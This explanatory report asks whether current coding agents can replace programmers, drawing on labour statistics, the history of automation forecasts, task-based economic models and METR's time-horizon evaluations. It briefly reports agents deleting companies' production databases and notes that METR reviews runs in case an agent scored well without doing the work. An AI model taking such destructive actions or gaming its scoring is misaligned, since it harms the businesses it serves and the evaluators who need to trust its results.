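# Can today's language models replace professional programmers for years, and what evidence would settle it?

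## What would it mean for a language model to replace a programmer?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text, including computer code and commands. Engineers train it on large amounts of text and code, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. On its own, an LLM only returns text, so a person who asks it for a program has to run the program themselves. A coding agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it read and edit a software project's files, run the program and act on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A user might report that overtime pay is wrong for shifts that cross midnight. The agent then searches the code, tries a change, runs the tests, tries again if they fail, and returns an edit.

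Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took up this question in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* LLMs could already solve more than 90 percent of the problems in two standard sets of Python exercises, but the researchers thought such exercises were too unlike real software development to settle the question, so they collected 980 harder problems from 11 real projects. They concluded "not yet" for the ten models they tested. That result is now two years old and is weak evidence about current models. Harder problems alone can't settle the question, because even a model that solved all 980 would have completed only tasks that somebody else had chosen and described. Whether that amounts to replacing a programmer depends on what programmers do and what "replace" means.

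### What employers pay programmers for

US official statistics divide the people commonly called programmers into two occupations, "computer programmers" and "software developers". Federal agencies that publish figures on occupations must use the Standard Occupational Classification, which sorts people mainly by the work they perform, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. The two occupations involve different work, at least on paper. *Computer Programmers*, also from the Bureau, says that programmers turn the designs of developers and engineers into instructions that a computer can follow, then test the result and fix it. Developers find out what users need, design a system to meet the need and plan how its parts will work together. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* adds that writing code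 is "not their primary responsibility". The Bureau counted about 121,200 programmers and 1.7 million developers in 2024, so most people commonly called programmers are classified as developers.

Programmers' and developers' work overlaps, since some developers write their own code and some businesses ask programmers to design. The committee in charge of the classification rejected a commenter's proposal to fold programmers into the developer category. It acknowledged that the industry might be heading that way but noted that large numbers of workers still had the title of programmer (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Docket Number 08-0524*, 2009). People who do both kinds of work are generally classified by the activity that requires more skill. A programmer who hands the coding to an agent and spends the freed time on design could therefore move from one official occupation to the other without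 anybody losing a job. The categories may also change, as the Bureau's *2028 SOC Revision* timetable schedules a new structure for 2027, to be used from 2028.

Even the narrower occupation involves much besides code. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, an entry in a public database of occupations, defines programmers as people who work from specifications written by others. Yet its task list includes consulting managers to clarify a program's purpose, helping operators when a program malfunctions, writing documentation and training users. Of the people surveyed, 66 percent reported constant contact with others. For developers, O*NET OnLine lists judging whether a design is feasible within time and cost limits, and setting the standards a system must meet.

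It is harder to say how much of the working week programmers spend on code. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks advised managers to allow one-sixth of a software task's schedule for coding. In *Let's talk about LLMs*, an April 2026 essay, a web programmer cites that figure and reports spending most of the remaining time finding out what people want, writing a first specification, dividing it into pieces, and testing prototypes. Brooks's figure is a scheduling guideline and the web programmer's account is a personal impression, so neither measures how programmers spend their time.

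### Earlier plans to do without programmers

The division between designing a program and writing it out goes back to the 1940s. Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann, whose volumes were the main programming textbooks until the early 1950s, gave the thinking to a planner and the transcription to a coder. This division fitted the work badly, according to *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003), a history of the occupation. Coders on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, often had to go back to the mathematics before they could finish their code, and some scientists eventually left the whole process to them.

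Languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL then let people write in something closer to algebra or English, which another program translated into machine instructions. The industry called this "automatic programming". Ensmenger writes that it was originally intended to eliminate the need for skilled programmers, but that it raised their status, because they had less tedious transcription to do and could spend more time on analysis and design. Better languages did not shorten the work of analysing and defining the problem, which Willis Ware, an industry analyst, estimated in 1965 to take at least half the hours on a project.

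The forecasts continued anyway. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, who won the Turing Award and a Nobel prize, thought the occupation was more likely to die out than to become all-powerful. He wrote that "More and more, computers will program themselves" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the early 1980s James Martin published a book called *Application Development Without Programmers*. In the preface, which Willison quotes in *Application development without programmers*, Martin argued partly that computers had become cheaper than people and were multiplying faster than programmers, so most computers would have to run at least partly without programmers. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay by a computer science teacher, describes a British product of 1981 called The Last One, whose creator meant it to be the last program a human would need to write. It also cites a 1987 newspaper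 headline that called programming "a profession with no future".

This record is weak evidence about LLMs. Anyone who looks for failed forecasts will find some, and the teacher grants that machines now write code in a way that no tool of the 1980s could. The history is more useful for showing how a forecast can correctly predict that tools will take over some work, yet be wrong that they will replace the workers. The tools did take over tasks that programmers used to spend their days on, but the programmers moved on to other tasks.

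### Tasks, jobs and a payroll company

Suppose a company calculates wages for several hundred client firms and employs one programmer, Dana, to maintain the software. Dana enters the new tax rates every January and corrects the overtime formula that fails at midnight. Each of these is a task, meaning a bounded piece of work with a stated goal that one person can hand to another and check afterwards.

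Dana also phones the client whose pension file looks odd and learns that the client and the benefits manager mean different things by "eligible". The evening before payday, Dana decides whether a strange total is a bug or a bonus. Nobody assigned Dana either task. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines a job as "a set of work activities performed by an individual". That definition works for a census, but it is too narrow for judging whether a model can replace a programmer, because a list of Dana's activities made today would omit any work that next year's tax law makes necessary. A fuller definition of a job is a paid position with continuing responsibility for results, including responsibility for work that nobody has specified yet.

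Now suppose Dana leaves, the company gives the work to a coding agent, and Luis, a developer on another team, spends two days a week writing instructions for the agent and reading its changes. The company has saved a salary, and the software needs two-fifths of the programmer hours it used to. This is labour saving, meaning the same output needs fewer programmer hours, whether or not any post disappears. But Luis now does a good part of Dana's job. A contractor who comes in whenever something breaks would also be doing part of it. If the company instead scraps its software and buys a package from a firm with its own programmers, Dana's post is gone, but the agent has not taken it over.

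Job replacement is stricter because it requires a programmer's work to continue to an acceptable standard without that programmer, and without another programmer taking it over. At the payroll company, a payroll manager who cannot program would tell the agent what the clients need and check a trial run before each payday, and the wages would still be correct.

A sceptic could reply that the manager has become the programmer. The teacher's essay supports this view, since it treats programming as mainly deciding exactly what a program should do and answering for that decision. The sceptic has a point if the manager spends most of the week spelling out rules for the agent, but if this takes only an hour or two, much of which the manager used to spend explaining the same things to Dana, the disagreement seems to be only about what "programmer" means. So anyone who reports a replacement should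 also report how many hours each person spent on each task.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who argue about whether AI can replace programmers may have any of four claims in mind.

| Claim | At the payroll company | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A model finishes many programming tasks | The agent corrects the overtime formula and enters the tax rates | Results on a fair sample of tasks |
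| A team needs fewer programmers | Luis and the agent produce what Luis and Dana used to | Hours and output of comparable teams, with and without the agent |
| A model has fully replaced at least one programmer for years | The agent keeps the software going and no programmer stands behind it | One thoroughly documented case |
| Models could replace most programmers | The same would work for most programmers at other employers | Outcomes for a representative sample of posts |

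The claim that a model has replaced at least one programmer is in principle the easiest to prove, because a single case would be enough if outsiders could inspect the accounts, the error records and the hours of everyone involved. For the same reason, it is hard to refute. If the payroll company gives up after six months and hires Dana back, that is evidence about its own software and agent, but another company may still have succeeded.

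A single case cannot establish the claim about most programmers. Dana's job might be unusually easy to replace, because the software is old and stable, the rules are set out in law, and each monthly payday exposes mistakes. A vendor's fifty satisfied customers cannot establish it either, because they chose to try replacement and may have had unusually easy jobs to fill. Testing the claim requires data from across the profession on what happens when employers try replacement in jobs that nobody selected for their ease (this report discusses the design of such trials later). Employment statistics cover the whole population, but they only record what employers did. Employers may cut programmers for reasons unrelated to AI, and they may keep programmers whom a model could replace.

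Labour saving falls in between. One careful comparison can show it for one team, but saving labour does not mean that anyone's job will be cut. The payroll company could keep both Dana and Luis, give each an agent, and take on twice as many clients.

The items on the list may not come true in order. Models could in principle be capable of replacing most programmers before they had replaced any programmer for years, simply because not enough time had passed. Someone who believes this about a model released last month has no long record to cite and must argue from shorter-term evidence about tasks, reliability and cost.

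### "Current", "economically" and "sustained"

The claim that a current model can economically replace a programmer for a sustained period contains three words that the two sides can read differently without noticing.

"Current" may refer to a frozen model, whose weights do not change while it works, or to a product whose maker keeps putting newer models behind the same name. An employer normally buys the product. But if the payroll company signs up in December 2026 and everything is running well in December 2028, the success may be due to a model that did not exist when it signed. The purchase would have worked out, but the result would not show whether the technology of 2026 was good enough. Testing a frozen model would show that, but the company would have to give up improvements that any sensible customer would want, and the test could last only as long as the vendor kept the old model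 available. Anyone reporting a case should state whether it tested a frozen model or an updated product.

"Economically" should refer to the total cost of acceptable work, which includes the model's usage fees, supervision time (the hours people spend specifying, checking and repairing the model's work), and the cost of any errors that get through. Suppose the payroll manager's time costs $60 an hour and the agent needs ten hours of it a week. That comes to $31,200 a year, nearly a third of the $98,670 that the median US computer programmer earned in 2024, before the company has paid any usage fees or corrected any payslips. At 32 hours a week, supervision would cost more than that salary even if the agent were free. The standard for acceptable work matters as much as the cost. Dana made mistakes too, so a fair standard would be Dana's own record over the previous few years, fixed before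 the agent starts so that nobody can lower it afterwards.

"Sustained" needs a stated period, and two years is a reasonable minimum. In the first year, the agent works on code that Dana left in good order, among colleagues who still remember why things are as they are, and it handles each annual event, such as the January tax change, only once. In the second year, it has to build on its own earlier changes. If those were careless, the January work will be slower or will go wrong in new places, and the payroll manager will ask for a programmer. Two years will still miss a lot, including the change of database that happens once a decade. But a five-year minimum would exclude every existing case, because no employer could have used a coding agent of the present kind for that long.

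## Why might a model do most of the tasks and still not do the job?

There is no long record of AI agents working in programming jobs, so people on both sides argue from what the work involves. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a PhD candidate there, compare software work to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding, which includes framing the problem, specifying what the software should do and planning the work. The middle layer is executing, which means designing and writing the code. The bottom layer is delivering, which runs from testing to release and maintenance. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer but left the other two about the same size.

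To fix an overtime bug at a payroll company, somebody first has to decide which day's rate applies to a shift that crosses midnight, which may mean reading a client's contract. An AI agent can then change the formula, but somebody still has to make sure that several hundred firms' wages will come out right, and answer to the clients if they don't.

### The evidence for the three layers

Narayanan and Kapoor start from how little time programmers spend writing code. A 2019 paper they cite put it at 9 to 61 percent of working time, depending on the study. When developers began handing most of their coding to agents in late 2025, many wrote blog posts reporting that their overall productivity had hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor looked for the bottlenecks in software engineers' writings and conversations. They concluded that these were deciding what to build, verifying and answering for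 the result, and gaining the deep understanding of the code and the business that these tasks require. This evidence is fairly soft because engineers, though they know their work better than anyone, also have reasons to believe that machines can't do the important parts of it.

Harder evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With agents that worked alongside them, developers wrote 741 percent more lines of code but released only 20 percent more versions of their software. The combined effect of all the tools, including agents that work unattended, was about 17 times as much code and 30 percent more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor understate this gap because they compare the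 eightfold rise in code from agents working alongside developers with the 30 percent rise in releases from all the tools. Some of the gap may come from the units, since a release can contain one small fix or a year's work. The researchers could also judge quality only indirectly.

CircleCI, which runs automated checks on software, saw a similar pattern across 28 million workflows. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, teams were extremely busy on the side copies where programmers prepare changes, while the flow of changes through the main version was flat or falling. Both datasets suggest that work piles up somewhere after the coding, but neither shows that only people can clear it.

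### Would better models thin the outer layers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that better models alone will not overcome the resistance of the outer layers. They accept that people will delegate more decisions to AI as it improves. But once every firm can delegate a decision, making it well no longer gives any firm an advantage, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to move their people to harder decisions. Because software keeps getting more complex, they see no limit to this process.

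That may well describe a company that competes with others to sell software. But it assumes there will always be some harder decision that people make better than models. The past growth of software is not evidence for this, because until recently no machine could make many of the decisions at all. It also fits Dana's job badly, because what the payroll company needs is correct wages. If an agent could one day make every decision needed to get wages right, the owner would have no reason to invent harder questions for Dana.

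Some decisions would remain with people however good the models became. Whether to keep a client whose records always arrive late, for example, depends on what the owner wants, and the owner can decide that without knowing how to program. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, automation eliminated only one outright, elevator operator. Passengers still choose which floor the elevator goes to, but they no longer need an operator to take them there.

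Delivering software includes checking it and being accountable for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI is so unreliable today that releasing critical code without fully testing and understanding it could ruin a company, which makes checking hard to hand over. Better models could weaken that objection. Their longer-term argument is that even if the technical barriers fell, societies could use law, policy and shared norms to keep people accountable. The engineer would then be like a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting.

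Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe software as a sector with very few regulatory barriers, though a law requiring a qualified programmer to sign off every release would prevent job replacement. The payroll company is responsible to its clients for wrong wages whether Dana, a contractor or an agent wrote the formula. It employs Dana partly because somebody has to understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it. How well depends on how often the agent is wrong, but companies already take responsibility for wages they calculate with purchased software whose code they have never seen.

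The argument that programming requires human understanding has a similar weakness. Responding to the essay, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AI also helps with deciding and verifying, but that the value of his work still depends on how deeply he understands the problems and the agents' solutions. That is a credible account of expert work at present, but a programmer needs this understanding in order to decide and verify, so a model that could do both acceptably would remove much of the need for it.

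The accountability argument is therefore a stronger reason to keep a person involved than to require that the person be a programmer. It gives the least reason to keep people who mainly implement what others have decided. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point when they note that "programming", as official statistics narrowly define it, was shrinking long before LLMs and pays much less than software engineering.

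### When tasks multiply

Economists have studied the same problem with a task-based model of automation, which treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credits a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane with shifting attention from occupations to tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo later distinguished between tasks that machines take over from people and new tasks that raise demand for people elsewhere. Supervising agents is one such new task, and it can be demanding. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it leaves Willison mentally exhausted by 11 a.m.

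Estimates of AI exposure also use the task-based model. Exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used to do. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, discusses a 2023 estimate that about 19 percent of US workers might see at least half of their tasks affected by LLMs. The researchers counted a task as directly exposed if an LLM could at least halve the time it takes. A person still has to spend the remaining time, so a job with 80 percent exposure need not lose 80 percent of its work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds that such studies cannot establish whether a firm will adopt the technology or a worker will lose a job.

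In many jobs, the value of one task depends on how well the others are done, but exposure scores usually add tasks together as if they were independent. A flawless formula is useless if it implements the wrong definition of overtime. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in 1993 with the O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad step can spoil the whole product.

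*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, applies the O-ring model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. Suppose a worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Output is then (ah/n)ⁿ. If a machine does k of the tasks at quality q, the worker divides the same hours equally among the remaining tasks, and output becomes qᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

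In a simple model, a person has a nine-hour day for three tasks: deciding, executing and delivering. The quality of each task equals the hours the person spends on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Working alone, the person gives each task three hours, so output is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine executes at the same quality, the person can spend four and a half hours on each of the other two tasks, and output rises to 3 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 60.75. The machine would be worth having even at less than half the person's quality, since output stays above 27 as long as the machine's quality exceeds 1.33. At a quality of 1, output falls to 20.25, and at zero there is no output, however well the person does the other two tasks.

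These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because doubling the time spent on a real task rarely doubles its quality. But they show how automating a large part of a job can make the person doing it more valuable, and why replacing that person entirely is harder. A machine that did all three tasks at two-thirds of the person's quality would produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, less than a third of the original output.

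### How much could automating the code save?

If AI removes a share s of a programmer's working time and everything else takes as long as before, each unit of output needs only 1 − s of the old time. Output per programmer can therefore rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its previous level. This is a maximum because it assumes that the programmer spends no time supervising the AI and can use every freed hour.

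Applying the formula requires knowing how programmers spend their time. For *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) asked developers at the software company SAP to estimate the hours they spent on different tasks in a typical week. Across the 21 usable answers, writing code took 29.04 percent of working time, debugging 13.91 percent and running tests 10.31 percent. The corresponding figures in a 2019 study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises, are 15, 14 and 8 percent, but the 15 percent includes reading code as well as writing it.

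| Work that AI removes entirely | SAP: share of time | SAP: maximum output | Microsoft: share of time | Microsoft: maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 29.04% | 1.41 times | 15% | 1.18 times |
| Coding and debugging | 42.95% | 1.75 times | 29% | 1.41 times |
| Coding, debugging and running tests | 53.26% | 2.14 times | 37% | 1.59 times |

Neither study describes the average programmer of December 2026. The SAP sample is tiny and comes from one company, and its members estimated their own hours and already used AI at work. The Microsoft data predate all these tools. If coding takes 9 to 61 percent of a programmer's time, as in the studies Narayanan and Kapoor cite, removing it would raise output to between 1.10 and 2.56 times its old level.

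An increase to 2.14 times would still be very large. Five programmers could do slightly more than ten did before, and whether the employer then cut posts would depend on how much more software it wanted. If specifying and checking the agent's work took time equal to a tenth of the old week, the maximum would fall from 2.14 to 1.76. Any such gain would save labour, but replacing the job would require s to reach 1, or people who are not programmers to take over the remaining work.

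Demirer and colleagues reach a tighter limit with a model of production in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. Anything below 1 means that the inputs complement each other, so extra code is of limited use without extra effort to review it. If AI produced unlimited code while effort at the next stage stayed fixed, output there would rise to (1 − w)^(−1/3) times its old level, where w is the percentage by which output initially rises when code increases by one percent. With an illustrative w of 0.5, unlimited code would raise output by 26 percent. The limit is so low because the formula holds review effort fixed, whereas in practice programmers would use the time they save on coding to review more.

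### The share of code that AI writes

Technology companies often report how much of their code AI writes. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 he put the share at over 30 percent. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, gave a figure of 65 percent in April 2026, as the company announced job cuts.

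The heads of companies that build the models have made forecasts in the same terms. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The next month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta guessed that AI might do half of software development within a year.

Developers spend only part of their week coding, so the share of code AI writes is larger than the share of working time it saves. If AI took over 65 percent of the SAP developers' coding time, it would remove about 19 percent of their week and raise their output to at most 1.23 times its old level. The maximum would be 1.35 times at 90 percent and 1.41 times, the figure in the table, at 100 percent. So even if Amodei's forecast had come true on schedule, most of these developers' work would have remained.

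The share of code that AI writes can also rise without saving anyone time. A programmer who writes 1,000 lines a week and has an agent add another 3,000 can report that AI writes 75 percent of the code, while still writing as much as before. Some of the agents' code is also never used. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions volunteered by open-source developers, in which only 44 percent of the agents' code survived into the changes that users saved. Compilers, which translate languages such as FORTRAN, have for decades written nearly all the instructions that computers run, so a high share of machine-written code does not show that machines have replaced programmers.

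In the same March 2025 conversation, Amodei distinguished writing all the code from doing the whole job. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions, but he expected AI to take over those parts eventually too.

### The case that the outer layers will give way

Agents already do more than write code. Demirer and colleagues describe how a developer can assign a problem to an agent as they would to a colleague, and the agent plans and tests the changes itself before submitting them for review. Some of this planning belongs to the deciding layer, and testing belongs to delivery. In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani likewise describes agents that investigate problems, implement plans, test the results and report back, leaving engineers to make decisions and to verify, approve and own the work.

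Releasing software usually means running commands, which agents can do with permission. Some developers have evidently given agents the access they need to do this, because Narayanan and Kapoor mention several agents that deleted companies' production databases. They regard these as unusual cases of poor supervision. The incidents don't show that agents can be trusted with that access.

There is also no obvious reason a model couldn't learn the outer layers. Junior programmers learn to write specifications, and companies have years of review comments and incident reports that developers could use to train a model. Picking up one company's habits on the job, as Dana did, is a separate difficulty for a model.

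The 0.25 estimated from GitHub describes particular tools in workflows that people had designed for themselves, so it is not necessarily a permanent feature of software. None of those tools worked at the release stage, and in Demirer and colleagues' model, a given improvement raises final output more if it comes closer to release. In the same model, a stage would need no person if AI's output there needed no review. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to loosen to the extent that tools produce code that needs less checking or take on later stages.

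Employers can also reorganise the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and lets a firm give AI several neighbouring steps in a row. The firm can then benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better. Suppose an agent diagnoses a bug, chooses between two repairs and tests the one it chose. A programmer might choose better, but would first have to read the diagnosis and then hand the work back, so the company may prefer to leave the choice to the agent. The researchers find that AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. In an earlier version of the paper, firms also decide how to bundle steps into jobs, weighing the benefits of specialisation against the costs of coordination.

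This weakens the calculation based on shares of the week, because the rest of the week may change once agents do the coding. The SAP developers spent 17.49 percent of their time in meetings, some of which presumably existed to coordinate programmers. Cutting a team from six programmers to three reduces the number of pairs who may need to talk from 15 to three. If automating all the coding, debugging and test running also made half the meetings unnecessary, the maximum output would rise from 2.14 to 2.63 times the old level.

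Progress could also look slow for a long time and then have a sudden effect. Removing 50% of the work doubles output per programmer, removing 90% multiplies it by 10, and removing 95% multiplies it by 20. Employers' incentives change in a similar way. Imas imagines a company that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the company still has to pay the worker afterwards, but if this is the last one, it saves the whole salary. A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that this implies such workers could become more and more valuable until, abruptly, nobody needed them. If that is right, the continued employment of programmers is weak evidence that the outer layers will keep needing them.

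This makes it plausible that the outer layers will shrink, but it doesn't establish that a current agent can do the work in them acceptably well. In the O-ring model, an agent that takes on the last task and does it badly can still ruin the product.

### What forecasters expect

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

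Patel argues that if AI could automate AI research, it could compress years of progress into one and soon overcome the weaknesses of present models. AI has advanced extremely fast in mathematics, where it has now solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Patel thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that suit AI best, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a model better. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "led" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. That figure comes closer to measuring responsibility than a share of code does, but leading a piece of work at an AI company is different from holding a job there.

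Patel does not think present models can do most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be the podcast's video editor, and considers well-scoped coding tasks only a small part of information technology work. Patel's change of mind therefore supports the view that a later model could replace programmers, and counts slightly against the claim that a current one can.

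In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making AI research much more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give the idea much credence. AI could replace programmers well before full automation, so neither forecast gives a date for programming.

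In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with Patel more about how quickly AI will change society than about how powerful it will become. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to know whether drug testing could be made faster. Applying the same approach to the June argument about software would mean asking whether companies could redesign how they specify, review and release it.

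Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Patel thinks progress in verifiable work will soon carry over to open-ended work, while Kapoor and colleagues want to keep testing long, messy tasks to find out. Dana's job includes both kinds of work. Anyone can check a new tax rate against the published table, but a strange total that appears the evening before payday has no published answer to check it against.

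## How much professional work can current models finish unaided?

Evaluators have tested current models on work with and without checkable answers. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and mostly cover checkable work. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used a success rate of 50 percent.

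### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs in case it scored well without doing the work.

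METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours and k is 1. The curve predicts that it will complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks.

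The 50 percent chance of success at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model is much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore have turned only some of the failures into successes.

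The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR also counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and nobody could easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. Similarly, two years of Dana's job at the payroll company are not a 4,000-hour task, because most of Dana's week consists of separate jobs that take a few minutes or a few hours. An agent wouldn't need a horizon of years to do those jobs.

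This supports the case for replacement, but METR bases its human times on professionals who start each task without prior context, and it compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. If a contractor needs two hours to find the overtime bug and an experienced employee like Dana needs 20 minutes, METR would count it as a two-hour task. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in eight hours.

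METR also warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work. Each has a clear specification and a result that a program can score. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass every test and still lack the documentation or tidiness a colleague would insist on.

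### A horizon of about a working week

During 2026 METR began to run out of tasks that were hard enough. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only five of those 31. The next month it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

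METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported on a new set of evaluations, including some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of tasks the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year if it continued.

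Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, roughly a working week. Progress has been near the top of the range Cotra thought likely.

The rate of growth is better established than the figure of a week. Faisal notes that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and more testing of the agents cannot correct a wrong estimate of how long a person would take. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) checked how much such errors matter. METR treats the average of the successful human attempts as exact. Varying that assumption changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by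 a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

Some of the errors understate the models' horizons. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful ones' times suggest. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and might affect the doubling time as well.

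The choice of tasks also matters. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that about 230 tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and that the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the result. It said this often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose about as METR assumes. So going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.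 Recent growth has been well above 30 minutes, where longer tasks are harder for the models.

### When nobody can check the answer automatically

METR's new evaluations also include work that calls for judgement. In one task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

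Models are getting better at this kind of work. A year ago METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, but presumably a design can earn a passing grade without being one a researcher would choose to spend weeks on. There are also few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

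Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the difference. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check each attempt. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where nobody can define success or where success takes months to see, such as choosing a research direction.

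METR's results on research judgement may underestimate how well models can program, because much of a programmer's work can be checked. Designing an AI evaluation is also specialist work that most programmers couldn't do either. But some of Dana's decisions, like the one about the strange total before payday, have no answer to check them against.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

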